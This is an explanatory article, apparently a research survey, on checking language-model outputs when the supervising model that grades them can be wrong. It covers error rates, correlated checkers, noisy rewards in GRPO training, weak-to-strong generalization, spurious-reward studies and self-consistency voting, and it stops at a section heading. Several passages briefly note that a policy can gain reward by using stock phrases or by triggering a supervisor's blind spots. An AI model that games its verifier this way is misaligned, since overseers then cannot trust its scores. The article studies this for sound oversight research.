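# Checking a Learned System's Outputs When the Supervising Model Can Be Wrong

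## A system graded by a supervisor that can be wrong

Large language models now answer mathematics questions, write software and summarise documents faster than people can check the results, so developers have handed much of the checking to other language models. One model writes an answer and another grades it. The grade is then used in a published score or to train the first model. The grading model also makes mistakes, and nobody checks most of its grades. How far a grade can be trusted depends on which mistakes the grading model makes and whether anything else would expose them.

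### Policy, supervisor and ground truth

In a simple example, one model answers mathematics questions and another marks the answers. The answering model is the policy, the usual term for a system whose behaviour training adjusts. The marking model is the supervisor, and its judgements are used to train or grade the policy. Ground truth is whether an answer is actually correct, regardless of the supervisor's verdict. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studies a supervisor that reads the question and the policy's solution, writes out its own reasoning, and then gives a verdict of correct or incorrect. This supervisor has no answer key, so its verdict depends entirely on its own competence.

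"Checker" is a broader term for any procedure that accepts or rejects an output. A person can be a checker, and so can a program that compares final answers with a key. A language model used as a checker is called a judge.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a system of this kind for mathematical proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The team trained a verifier to predict those scores, then used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a proof generator. Here the generator is the policy, the verifier is the supervisor, and the mathematicians' scores are the closest to ground truth. The two models were closely related because the team started the generator from the verifier's trained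 weights in each round. In the last two rounds, the team replaced the mathematicians' annotation entirely with labels produced by repeated verifier analyses and model checks of those analyses. The team reports that these labels aligned well with expert judgement.

Ground truth depends on what the designer wants. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a right answer reached through faulty steps counts as correct if only the final answer matters, but as an error if the reasoning matters too. Shao and colleagues turned to proofs because a right answer can come from faulty reasoning. In the example below, "correct" means that the final answer is right.

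### What a marked score measures

Two numbers describe how a checker errs. The false accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. (Papers on training usually write "false positive" and "false negative". Papers on evaluation prefer specificity, which is one minus the false accept rate, and sensitivity, which is one minus the false reject rate.)

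Suppose the policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The supervisor accepts 90% of the right answers (630) and 30% of the wrong ones (90), for a total of 720. Treating the acceptance rate as accuracy gives 72%, close to the true 70%, because the 90 wrong answers the supervisor accepted nearly offset the 70 right answers it rejected. Yet 12.5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its expected score for a policy is 0.3 plus 0.6 times the policy's true accuracy. The score equals the true accuracy only when that accuracy is 75%; it is too high for less accurate policies and too low for more accurate ones. If a policy improved from 50% to 90% accuracy, its expected score would rise from 60% to 84%,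 so a 40-point improvement would look like 24 points. The multiplier, 0.6, is one minus the sum of the two error rates and is known as Youden's J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that J also affects whether a policy can learn from the judge's verdicts at all.

If we know the supervisor's error rates, we can calculate the true accuracy from the acceptance rate. Subtracting 0.3, the rate at which the supervisor accepts wrong answers, from 0.72 and dividing by its J of 0.6 gives 0.70. This corrects the average but doesn't show which 90 of the 720 accepted answers are wrong. The error rates normally come from a set of answers that people have marked, and rates measured on one policy or kind of question may not fit another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to mark biology answers by two small models. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09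 for Gemma 3 12B, and the interval for Gemma included zero, the value at which a verdict carries no information.

Real checkers have error rates close to the round numbers in the example. Gupta and Joshi report a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. A rule-based program on the same set rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either take the judge's output as ground truth or adjust it with rules of thumb. Shao and colleagues did something similar on 91 in-house problems, where they measured proof quality by a majority vote of eight analyses from their own final verifier. That score measures agreement with the supervisor. Their results on competition problems deserve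 more weight because they brought in mathematicians for those.

### What another checker adds

An obvious remedy is to add a second checker, here assumed to have the same error rates as the supervisor, and keep only the answers that both accept.

| Stage | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| After the supervisor | 630 | 90 | 720 | 12.5% |
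| After a second checker with independent errors | 567 | 27 | 594 | 4.5% |
| After a second checker with the same errors | 630 | 90 | 720 | 12.5% |

If the second checker's errors are independent of the supervisor's, it passes 90% of the 630 correct answers and 30% of the 90 wrong ones. This leaves 594 answers, of which 27 are wrong, and discards another 63 correct ones. If the second checker errs on exactly the same cases as the supervisor, it accepts the same 720 answers and the error rate does not change.

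Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, uses odds to describe the favourable case, in which the checks are independent. The policy's answers start at 7 correct to 3 wrong. Each check accepts correct answers at a rate of 0.9 and wrong ones at 0.3, so it multiplies the odds by 3. One check raises the odds to 7 to 1, and two raise them to 21 to 1. A check that repeats the supervisor's verdicts leaves the odds unchanged.

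Independence here means independence given the ground truth. Among the correct answers, one checker's verdict must give no information about the other's, and the same must hold among the wrong answers. We condition on the ground truth because any two competent checkers will often agree, since both respond to whether the answer is right. Two checkers that each accepted 72% of answers, independently and at random, would both accept about 518 of the 1,000 answers. The two independent checkers both accept 594, and they give the same verdict in 748 cases. The checker that adds nothing agrees with the supervisor in all 1,000. High agreement between two checkers is therefore poor evidence that either is right, since shared errors can produce it as well as shared competence.

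The same error rate can also arise in either situation. With a 30% false accept rate, every wrong answer might have a 30% chance of being accepted on each attempt, in which case running the same supervisor again is a real second check. Or 30% of the wrong answers might contain a kind of mistake the supervisor never catches, while it always catches the rest. One pass over the data can't distinguish these cases. Han treats the chance of a false accept as varying from one wrong answer to another, and uses that variation to derive the cases between these extremes. In the example, if the two checkers' verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3, about 46 wrong answers pass both checks, compared with 27 if the false accepts are independent and 90 if they are all shared. A second check can even increase the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. If the second checker shares all the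 supervisor's false accepts but makes independent false rejects, 657 answers pass both checks and 13.7% of them are wrong.

The policy's own mistakes also matter, because they determine which wrong answers the supervisor sees. Suppose a policy has learned a false version of a theorem from its training text. A supervisor trained on the same text may have learned the same false version and accept a proof that uses it. The supervisor could be excellent at catching wrong answers from a textbook but bad at catching this policy's. Han concludes that anyone who wants the false accept rate must measure it on the policy's own errors.

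A model that reviews its own work is the clearest case of a common source. Song (2026) observes in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that when a model reviews its answer in the same conversation, the reviewer and the writer share training data, parameters and context. Opening a new conversation removes only the shared context. Switching to a different model changes the parameters but does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave each verifier six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images, with the source hidden. Verifiers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after accounting for how lenient each verifier was and how persuasive each model's errors were. Shao and colleagues found that when their generator wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to claim success even where the separate verifier easily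 found flaws. Its self-assessment improved only when they trained it to assess its own proofs.

A supervisor's verdicts therefore lack an independent signal, meaning evidence whose errors, given the ground truth, are unrelated to those of the policy or the supervisor. Checkers can be more or less independent in this sense, and finding out how independent real ones are requires measurement.

### From verdict to reward

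Reinforcement learning uses the supervisor's verdicts to update the policy. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the policy writes several answers to the same question and the supervisor gives each one a reward, say 1 for accept and 0 for reject. *RM-R1* (2025) describes using the group's average reward as the baseline. The usual version divides the difference between each answer's reward and that baseline by the spread of rewards within the group. Training then makes above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable, with limits on how far each update can move the policy. Suppose the supervisor accepts four of eight answers. The average and the spread are both 0.5, so each accepted answer gets a weight of +1 and each rejected answer gets −1. If one accepted answer is wrong, it gets the same weight as the three correct ones. If the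 supervisor accepts all eight, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false accepts.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the supervisor as a noisy channel that flips the true reward at fixed rates. They assume that the chance of a flip depends only on whether the answer is correct. They note that this can fail, since a stock phrase may make the supervisor more likely to accept a wrong answer. The assumption can also fail if errors on different answers to the same question are correlated, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) sets out to measure how strongly they are.

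When the supervisor checks answers before use, the policy no longer changes, and the verdict only decides which answers are released. In the example, 12.5% of the released answers are wrong, and that figure holds as long as new questions and answers resemble the old ones. A false reject does little harm if the policy can try again; Han notes that it reduces the system's throughput but doesn't affect the precision of the released answers. During training, the same false reject pushes the policy away from a correct answer, and a false accept rewards a mistake. The policy's mistakes also change as it learns, and *Variation in Verification* reports that the capability of the model that writes the answers affects how easily a verifier can detect its errors. A false accept rate from the start of training may therefore not hold at the end.

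Shao and colleagues checked at both points. After training, they gave their final model the hardest competition problems. The model started with a pool of 64 candidate proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. The same model wrote and checked every proof. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proofs and judged five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad fully solved. A model's checks of its own proofs can therefore be quite useful after training of this kind, though establishing that required human graders.

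### Five proposed answers

Researchers have proposed five broad ways of handling a supervisor that can be wrong. The first is to use its verdicts as they are, on the argument that learning can succeed if they are right often enough. The second is to have the policy supply its own signal by answering the same question many times and treating the most frequent answer as correct. The third is to combine several fallible checkers in the hope that each will catch errors the others miss. The fourth is to use evidence from outside the model, for instance by running a program against tests or putting a proof through a formal proof checker. The fifth is human validation, in which people grade some of the outputs themselves and use the results to measure, correct or overrule the models.

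## The case that a flawed supervisor is good enough

A student model can end up better than a supervisor that labels some answers wrongly. If the wrong labels follow no pattern, their effects on the student largely cancel out, while the correct labels consistently push it toward the right answers. The student may also already have the abilities it needs. A large language model learns a lot of mathematics and programming from its training text, so the supervisor may only need to indicate which of those abilities the task requires.

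### Students that outperform their supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). To study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, they used a small model as a stand-in for the person. They fine-tuned the small model (trained it further) on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to estimate the best score it could reach.

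The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of language classification questions, chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer).

The team measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is the student's improvement over its supervisor divided by the improvement that correct labels would have brought. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

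Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the margin varied widely. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors and over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. The result was weakest on reward modelling, the task closest to real supervision because developers use reward models to train chatbots. There, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

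The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, whereas a student that was always right would agree exactly that often. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data would learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly and gain nothing. A small model's errors depend on the example, so they don't cancel out with more examples.

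To reduce the copying, the team added a "confidence loss", an extra term in the training objective that favours the student's own confident predictions even where the labels disagree. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little, or did harm, when the two models were similar in size, and none of the team's methods worked in every setting. The confidence loss depends on the student's predictions usually being better than the labels. The team also warned that its students' training text already contained human work of the standard the tasks required, an advantage that future systems might lack.

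Later theory explained part of the gain. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student that learns to predict a number from a supervisor's predictions. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's once training is over. They prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

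where both errors are average squared distances from the truth. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof is geometric. Training picks, from all the functions the student can learn, the one closest to the supervisor's. If the true function is also in that set, and the set is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members), then moving from the supervisor's function to the one training picks must bring the student closer to the truth. The set is convex when a developer trains only the model's final linear layer, but it need not be when training adjusts the whole network. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the student's improvement over the supervisor closely matched the amount of disagreement between them.

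Under these assumptions, the student improves by failing to reproduce some of its supervisor's errors. If it can reproduce all of them, its misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no gain. The guarantee therefore depends on how far the two models differ.

### What random errors do to a reward

The effect of random errors is easier to calculate in reinforcement learning, where the supervisor only accepts or rejects answers. Let *a* be the false accept rate and *b* the false reject rate, and let *c* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns a reward of 1 with probability *a*, and a correct answer earns it with probability 1 − *b*. A single equation covers both cases:

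expected reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*c* = *a* + J*c*.

In the running example, the expected reward is 0.3 for a wrong answer and 0.9 for a correct one, a difference of J = 0.6.

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share *q* of the policy's answers is correct, the expected average is *a* + J*q*, and subtracting it leaves J(*c* − *q*). The constant *a* drops out because it raises every answer's expected reward equally. The results below are for four supervisors and a policy that is right 70% of the time.

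| Supervisor | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | J | Correct answer, relative to average | Wrong answer, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| Running example | 90% | 30% | 0.6 | +0.18 | −0.42 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading | 40% | 60% | −0.2 | −0.06 | +0.14 |

The supervisor in the running example gives 60% of the perfect supervisor's signal, in the right direction. Dividing by the spread of rewards, as GRPO usually does, raises this only slightly, to 61%. The coin toss favours neither kind of answer, and the misleading supervisor makes wrong answers more likely. Even a very lenient supervisor can have a positive J. One that accepts every correct answer and 95% of wrong ones has a J of 0.05.

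*Rate or Fate?* follows this signal through a whole course of training. If *p* is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, *η* the learning rate and *σ* the spread of rewards, then in the simplest version of the model

rate of change of *p* = −*η*(J/*σ*)*p*²(1 − *p*)².

J is the only factor that can change sign, so *p* falls towards zero when J is positive, rises towards one when J is negative, and has no tendency to move when J is zero. The title expresses the conclusion that noise with a positive J changes the rate of learning but not its fate, the final accuracy. At J = 0.5, the policy needs about twice as many training steps as with perfect rewards.

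That estimate is too optimistic for the late stages of training. In the same model, if the supervisor makes no false rejects, the remaining error eventually falls as the inverse square of training time. With any false rejects, it falls only as the inverse of training time, so cutting the remaining error tenfold takes ten times as long instead of about three times. The policy must also get a question right occasionally at the start, because this kind of training only raises the probability of answers the policy already produces. The theory therefore supports the claim that a flawed supervisor can bring out existing abilities, but gives no reason to expect it to teach new ones.

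### Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

To test the theory, *Rate or Fate?* trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, to write Python programs while corrupting the test results at chosen rates. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But the final scores differed after the same amount of training. Gupta and Joshi list a score of 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts. A developer with a limited training budget therefore loses accuracy as well as time, and the size of the loss depends on both J and the mix of errors.

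In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported a much smaller loss. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a second network's estimate instead of the group average. For a randomly chosen share of questions, they reversed the reward on every answer. Reversing rewards on 40% of questions gives a J of only 0.2, yet the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed.

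Another of their experiments makes this result harder to interpret. The team stopped checking answers and rewarded the policy for using any of 40 phrases common in good solutions, such as "We know that". The score still peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the policy's reasoning became so long that it hit the length limit before it gave an answer. If rewarding stock phrases can produce most of the improvement, most of it didn't depend on correct verdicts. Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly activates reasoning the model learned earlier. That is encouraging for anyone training this model on this task, but it is little evidence of how accurate a supervisor must be when the policy has more to learn.

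The same team also tried reward models with natural errors on open-ended requests for help, comparing policies trained with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. GPT-4o judged the answers to 200 requests, and human evaluators broadly agreed with it. The policy trained with the 85% model had a net advantage of only 4 percentage points over the one trained with the 75% model, but the one trained with the 65% model was clearly worse. Moderate accuracy may therefore be good enough even when the errors aren't artificial.

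Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, examined how the arrangement of errors matters. They trained policies on 374 short Python problems from the standard MBPP set, each with three tests, and evaluated them on 90 others with uncorrupted tests. In the main experiment, they reversed all the test results for entire groups of answers. With clean rewards, the Qwen3 8B policy passed 89.0% of tests late in training. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered that score by less than one point on average, reversing 30% lowered it by two, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. The sample is small, though, and at 20% the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

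Errors scattered across individual answers did more damage than errors that reversed whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the policy's best score was 86.4% with individual answers reversed and 89.1% with whole groups reversed, compared with 90.0% for clean rewards. Reversing a whole group reverses its update. If this happens with probability *p*, the average update is 1 − 2*p* times the clean one, so it keeps the same direction as long as *p* is below 50%. Reversing single answers changes which answers stand out within a group and the spread that GRPO divides by. Lv and colleagues had argued instead that errors on individual answers only weaken the reward signal. The two teams used different training methods, and Plesner and colleagues had only two runs for each kind of scattered error on this model, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

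The most practical experiment in that work replaced the program that runs the tests with a language model that predicts whether each test would pass. The policy scored 48.7% before training. Training with a 30-billion-parameter verifier raised its score to 87.1%, close to the clean result of 90.0%, while training with a 4-billion-parameter verifier raised it to only 70.4%. The verifiers differed in both how often they erred and which cases they got wrong, and the team ran each only once, so the results can't separate the effects of these two differences.

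### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the supervisor's error rates can try to undo their effect on the reward. Cai and colleagues first do this by adjusting each individual reward with the formula that recovers true accuracy from an acceptance rate. In the running example, an accepted answer receives (1 − 0.3)/0.6, or about 1.17, and a rejected one receives −0.5. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect supervisor.

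Using the corrected rewards in ordinary GRPO has no effect. The correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO's own subtraction and division within each group cancel the change. The team therefore applies the corrected values after that stage, directly as the weights that determine the update. The correction also amplifies noise when J is small. At J = 0.1, it multiplies every reward and its random variation by ten.

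Their other method avoids the division and needs only the false reject rate. In the example, each accepted answer gets a weight of 0.1 and each rejected answer gets −0.9. Correct answers then have an average weight of zero, because nine acceptances at 0.1 balance one rejection at −0.9. Wrong answers average −0.6. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of correct ones.

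The team tested both methods on four small models and six sets of mathematics problems, with five runs per setting. Both did better than uncorrected training and came close to the results for clean rewards, and the method without division was more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report from this work that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on a test of science questions after uncorrected training with noisy rewards.

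In practice someone has to estimate the rates. Cai and colleagues give a small language model a random sample of the answers that a rule-based program rejected and count how many it accepts. They assume that every answer the program accepted is correct. That assumption is reasonable for a strict program that almost never accepts a wrong answer, but not for a language-model judge that accepts a third of wrong answers. The corrections also use one pair of rates for all questions, so if the rates vary between questions, the corrections are right only on average.

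### Errors that cluster

Real errors do vary with the question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* examined 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each group answering the same mathematics question, and found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors within a group. Averaging over eight answers therefore reduces the checker's errors only as much as averaging over about 1.7 answers with independent errors would (8/(1 + 7 × 0.53)).

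Part of the correlation may come from some questions being harder than others, and the measurement doesn't separate this from other causes. The correlation also appears to depend on the form of the answer. It was near zero for answers with units and about 0.69 for answers containing square roots, which rule-based checkers often misread. A preliminary sample from a larger Qwen model gave a higher overall correlation, 0.66.

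Clustered errors aren't always harmful. If a checker wrongly rejects all eight correct answers, the policy merely learns nothing from that question. In the coding experiments, the errors from whole-group reversals were perfectly clustered and did less damage than scattered errors. But Plesner and colleagues made a new choice of which groups to reverse each time a question came up, so later repetitions usually repaired the harm. They note that this doesn't represent a checker with a lasting blind spot, which would make the same error every time.

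A supervisor can also have a lasting blind spot even when its average J is high. Suppose J is 0.7 on 90% of questions and −0.3 on the rest. The average is 0.6, as in the running example, but on one question in ten the reward favours wrong answers. The equation in *Rate or Fate?* applies to each question separately, so it predicts that the policy will get worse on those questions unless what it learns from the other questions carries over.

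Evidence from real test suites is fairly reassuring. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families against unit tests that accept some wrong programs. Such tests are lenient but have a positive J on average. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common in any family, and in one they became slightly rarer. However, the same tasks tended to leak across families, with a correlation of about 0.7 between a task's leakiness for one family and its leakiness for another, and the paper warns against judging a reward by its average error rate.

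Some models also tolerate much less noise than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the question-reversal experiments when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak reasoning and restrict their claim to models that reason well. In El Mansouri's experiments, which Gupta and Joshi also summarise, purely random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the usual limit on the size of each update recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the training setup explains some of the loss. All these results concern errors unrelated to what the policy tends to write. Errors are more dangerous when they match the policy's own mistakes or when the policy can learn to trigger them.

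### The dispute over spurious rewards

Much of the evidence that a flawed supervisor is good enough comes from Qwen models solving public mathematics problems, and those models sometimes improve without any valid supervision. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help Llama3 and OLMo2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and the team advised researchers to test training methods on several model families.

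Random rewards have a J of zero, so the reward equation predicts no gain from them. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the observed gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. Clipping can strengthen habits the model already has, even when the rewards carry no information. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* treats clipping as a minor effect when updates are small, but at J = 0 the main effect disappears, so clipping can determine the outcome.

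Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a simpler explanation, that the Qwen models' training data had included the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct final answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after the Qwen model's release, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

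The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. Those three conditions have J values of 1, 0 and −1, so the results on these problems fit the theory. The experiment doesn't show how much a supervisor with a J of 0.6 or 0.2 would have achieved.

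Later work supports parts of both accounts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its choices, and that this change in spread can't replace informative rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of a Qwen model. However, it counts any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

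On either explanation, a Qwen model's improvement on MATH-500 is weak evidence that it learned anything from its supervisor's verdicts. That includes the 72.02% that Lv and colleagues obtained with the verdicts reversed on 40% of questions. The model's starting score of 5% may also exaggerate the improvement. Wu and colleagues found that untuned Qwen models score far below their ability when a prompt uses the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training is adjustment to that format.

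This objection applies less to results from other models and tasks, which also involve milder noise. In the coding experiments by Plesner and colleagues, Zhipu AI's GLM4 9B rose from 60.9% before training to 88.4% with clean rewards and 89.5% with 10% of groups reversed, averaged over three runs each. Llama 3.1 8B reached a best score of 65.8% with clean rewards and 65.1% in a single run with the same noise.

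## The case for a system's agreement with itself

A policy's own answers can also serve as evidence. Language models generate text partly at random, so a policy that answers the same question many times will give different answers, and the one it gives most often may be more reliable than any single attempt. This method needs neither an answer key nor a second model, but every answer comes from the same source, so a mistake built into the policy can become the most common answer.

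### Voting over repeated answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google Research introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompt the model to reason step by step and have it write many solutions, sampling each word instead of always taking the most likely one. A program then extracts the answer at the end of each solution, ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent answer.

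"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" includes a problem that asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When the model always took the most likely word, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The method, which picks the most common answer among the sampled solutions, relies on sound reasoning reaching the same answer by many routes, while different mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

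Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. All four models tested improved on that set, but the weakest, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a puzzle that required joining the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored zero both with and without voting, since a vote can only select an answer that the model sometimes produces.

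The team also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Agreement between solutions was more informative than the model's confidence in any one of them. The share of solutions that agreed with the winning answer also correlated strongly with accuracy, so a narrow win is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Sampling five or ten solutions gave most of the benefit.

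Self-consistency works wherever a program can check whether two answers are the same, as with numbers and multiple-choice options. Essays and proofs would need some other measure of agreement. The vote also compares only final answers, so it can't detect a right answer reached through faulty steps.

### When the most frequent answer is wrong

More samples help only if the correct answer is the policy's single most likely answer, though it doesn't need to be more likely than all the wrong answers combined. In one case, the policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time, a particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and many rare answers the remaining 25%. In a second case, the correct answer has 35% and the leading wrong answer has 40%. The table gives the approximate chance that the vote returns the correct answer in each case, with ties broken at random.

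| Samples | Correct answer 40%, leading wrong answer 35% | Correct answer 35%, leading wrong answer 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 40 | 64% | 36% |
| 100 | 72% | 28% |
| 400 | 88% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% |

Forty samples are enough to eliminate the rare answers, so the chance of a correct result rises slightly even in the right-hand column. After that, the vote moves toward whichever answer has 40%, and with 1,000 samples it reliably picks that answer, whether or not it is correct. The vote counts are about 400 to 350 in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the winning answer is correct.

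*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error. The policy's most likely answer may be wrong, or the sample may be too small to identify it. Extra samples reduce only the second kind of error.

The most frequent answer is often wrong on hard questions. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers from Qwen3-4B-Base for each problem in a set of competition mathematics. The correct answer was often among the 64 but was not the most frequent. The most frequent answer was also much less likely to be correct when few of the 64 agreed on it.

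### Checks across related questions

Repeating a question exposes only errors that vary between attempts. A system that gives the same wrong answer every time may still contradict itself when someone asks a related question. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this into a test for systems whose individual answers nobody can check. The test uses questions whose correct answers must have a known logical relation, and checks whether the system's answers have it too. For example, if a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A lower figure proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one.

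The team applied the test to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. In a position without pawns or castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the engine's evaluation should stay the same. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 200,000 such positions chosen at random, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Letting the engine search eight times as many continuations made large inconsistencies only three to seven times rarer. An algorithm that searched for positions with contradictory ratings found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A system that passes on randomly chosen questions may therefore still fail on others.

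Language models failed simpler tests. GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse over time, and GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant the same suspect bail when the suspect's record listed more crimes. Each contradiction is a real error that can be found without ground truth. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a forecaster can be consistent and still wrong. For example, it could be wrongly certain that Argentina will win a tournament and equally certain that Argentina will get through the group stage.

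Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how serious a contradiction is. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as betting prices and calculate the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against them. If the forecaster gives an event probability *a* and gives its opposite probability *b*, then

guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

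The gambler's profit is zero when the probabilities *a* and *b* add up to 1. In the standard market, where the stakes are around a dollar, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 earn the gambler about one cent. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss 1 by 0.1 but earn nearly six cents, because an error of a given size matters more when one outcome is almost certain.

The team wrote ten such checks and applied them to forecasters built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. After excluding forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, they found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but other checks were barely informative. Consistency can therefore help a developer choose between forecasters years before the predicted events happen.

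Consistency was much less useful as a target. The team built a forecaster that adjusted its probabilities to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they had optimised for, but not on the others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. This makes sense because a forecaster that gives 0.6 to both an event and its opposite can become consistent by lowering either number, and consistency gives no reason to choose one over the other.

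### Agreement as a training reward

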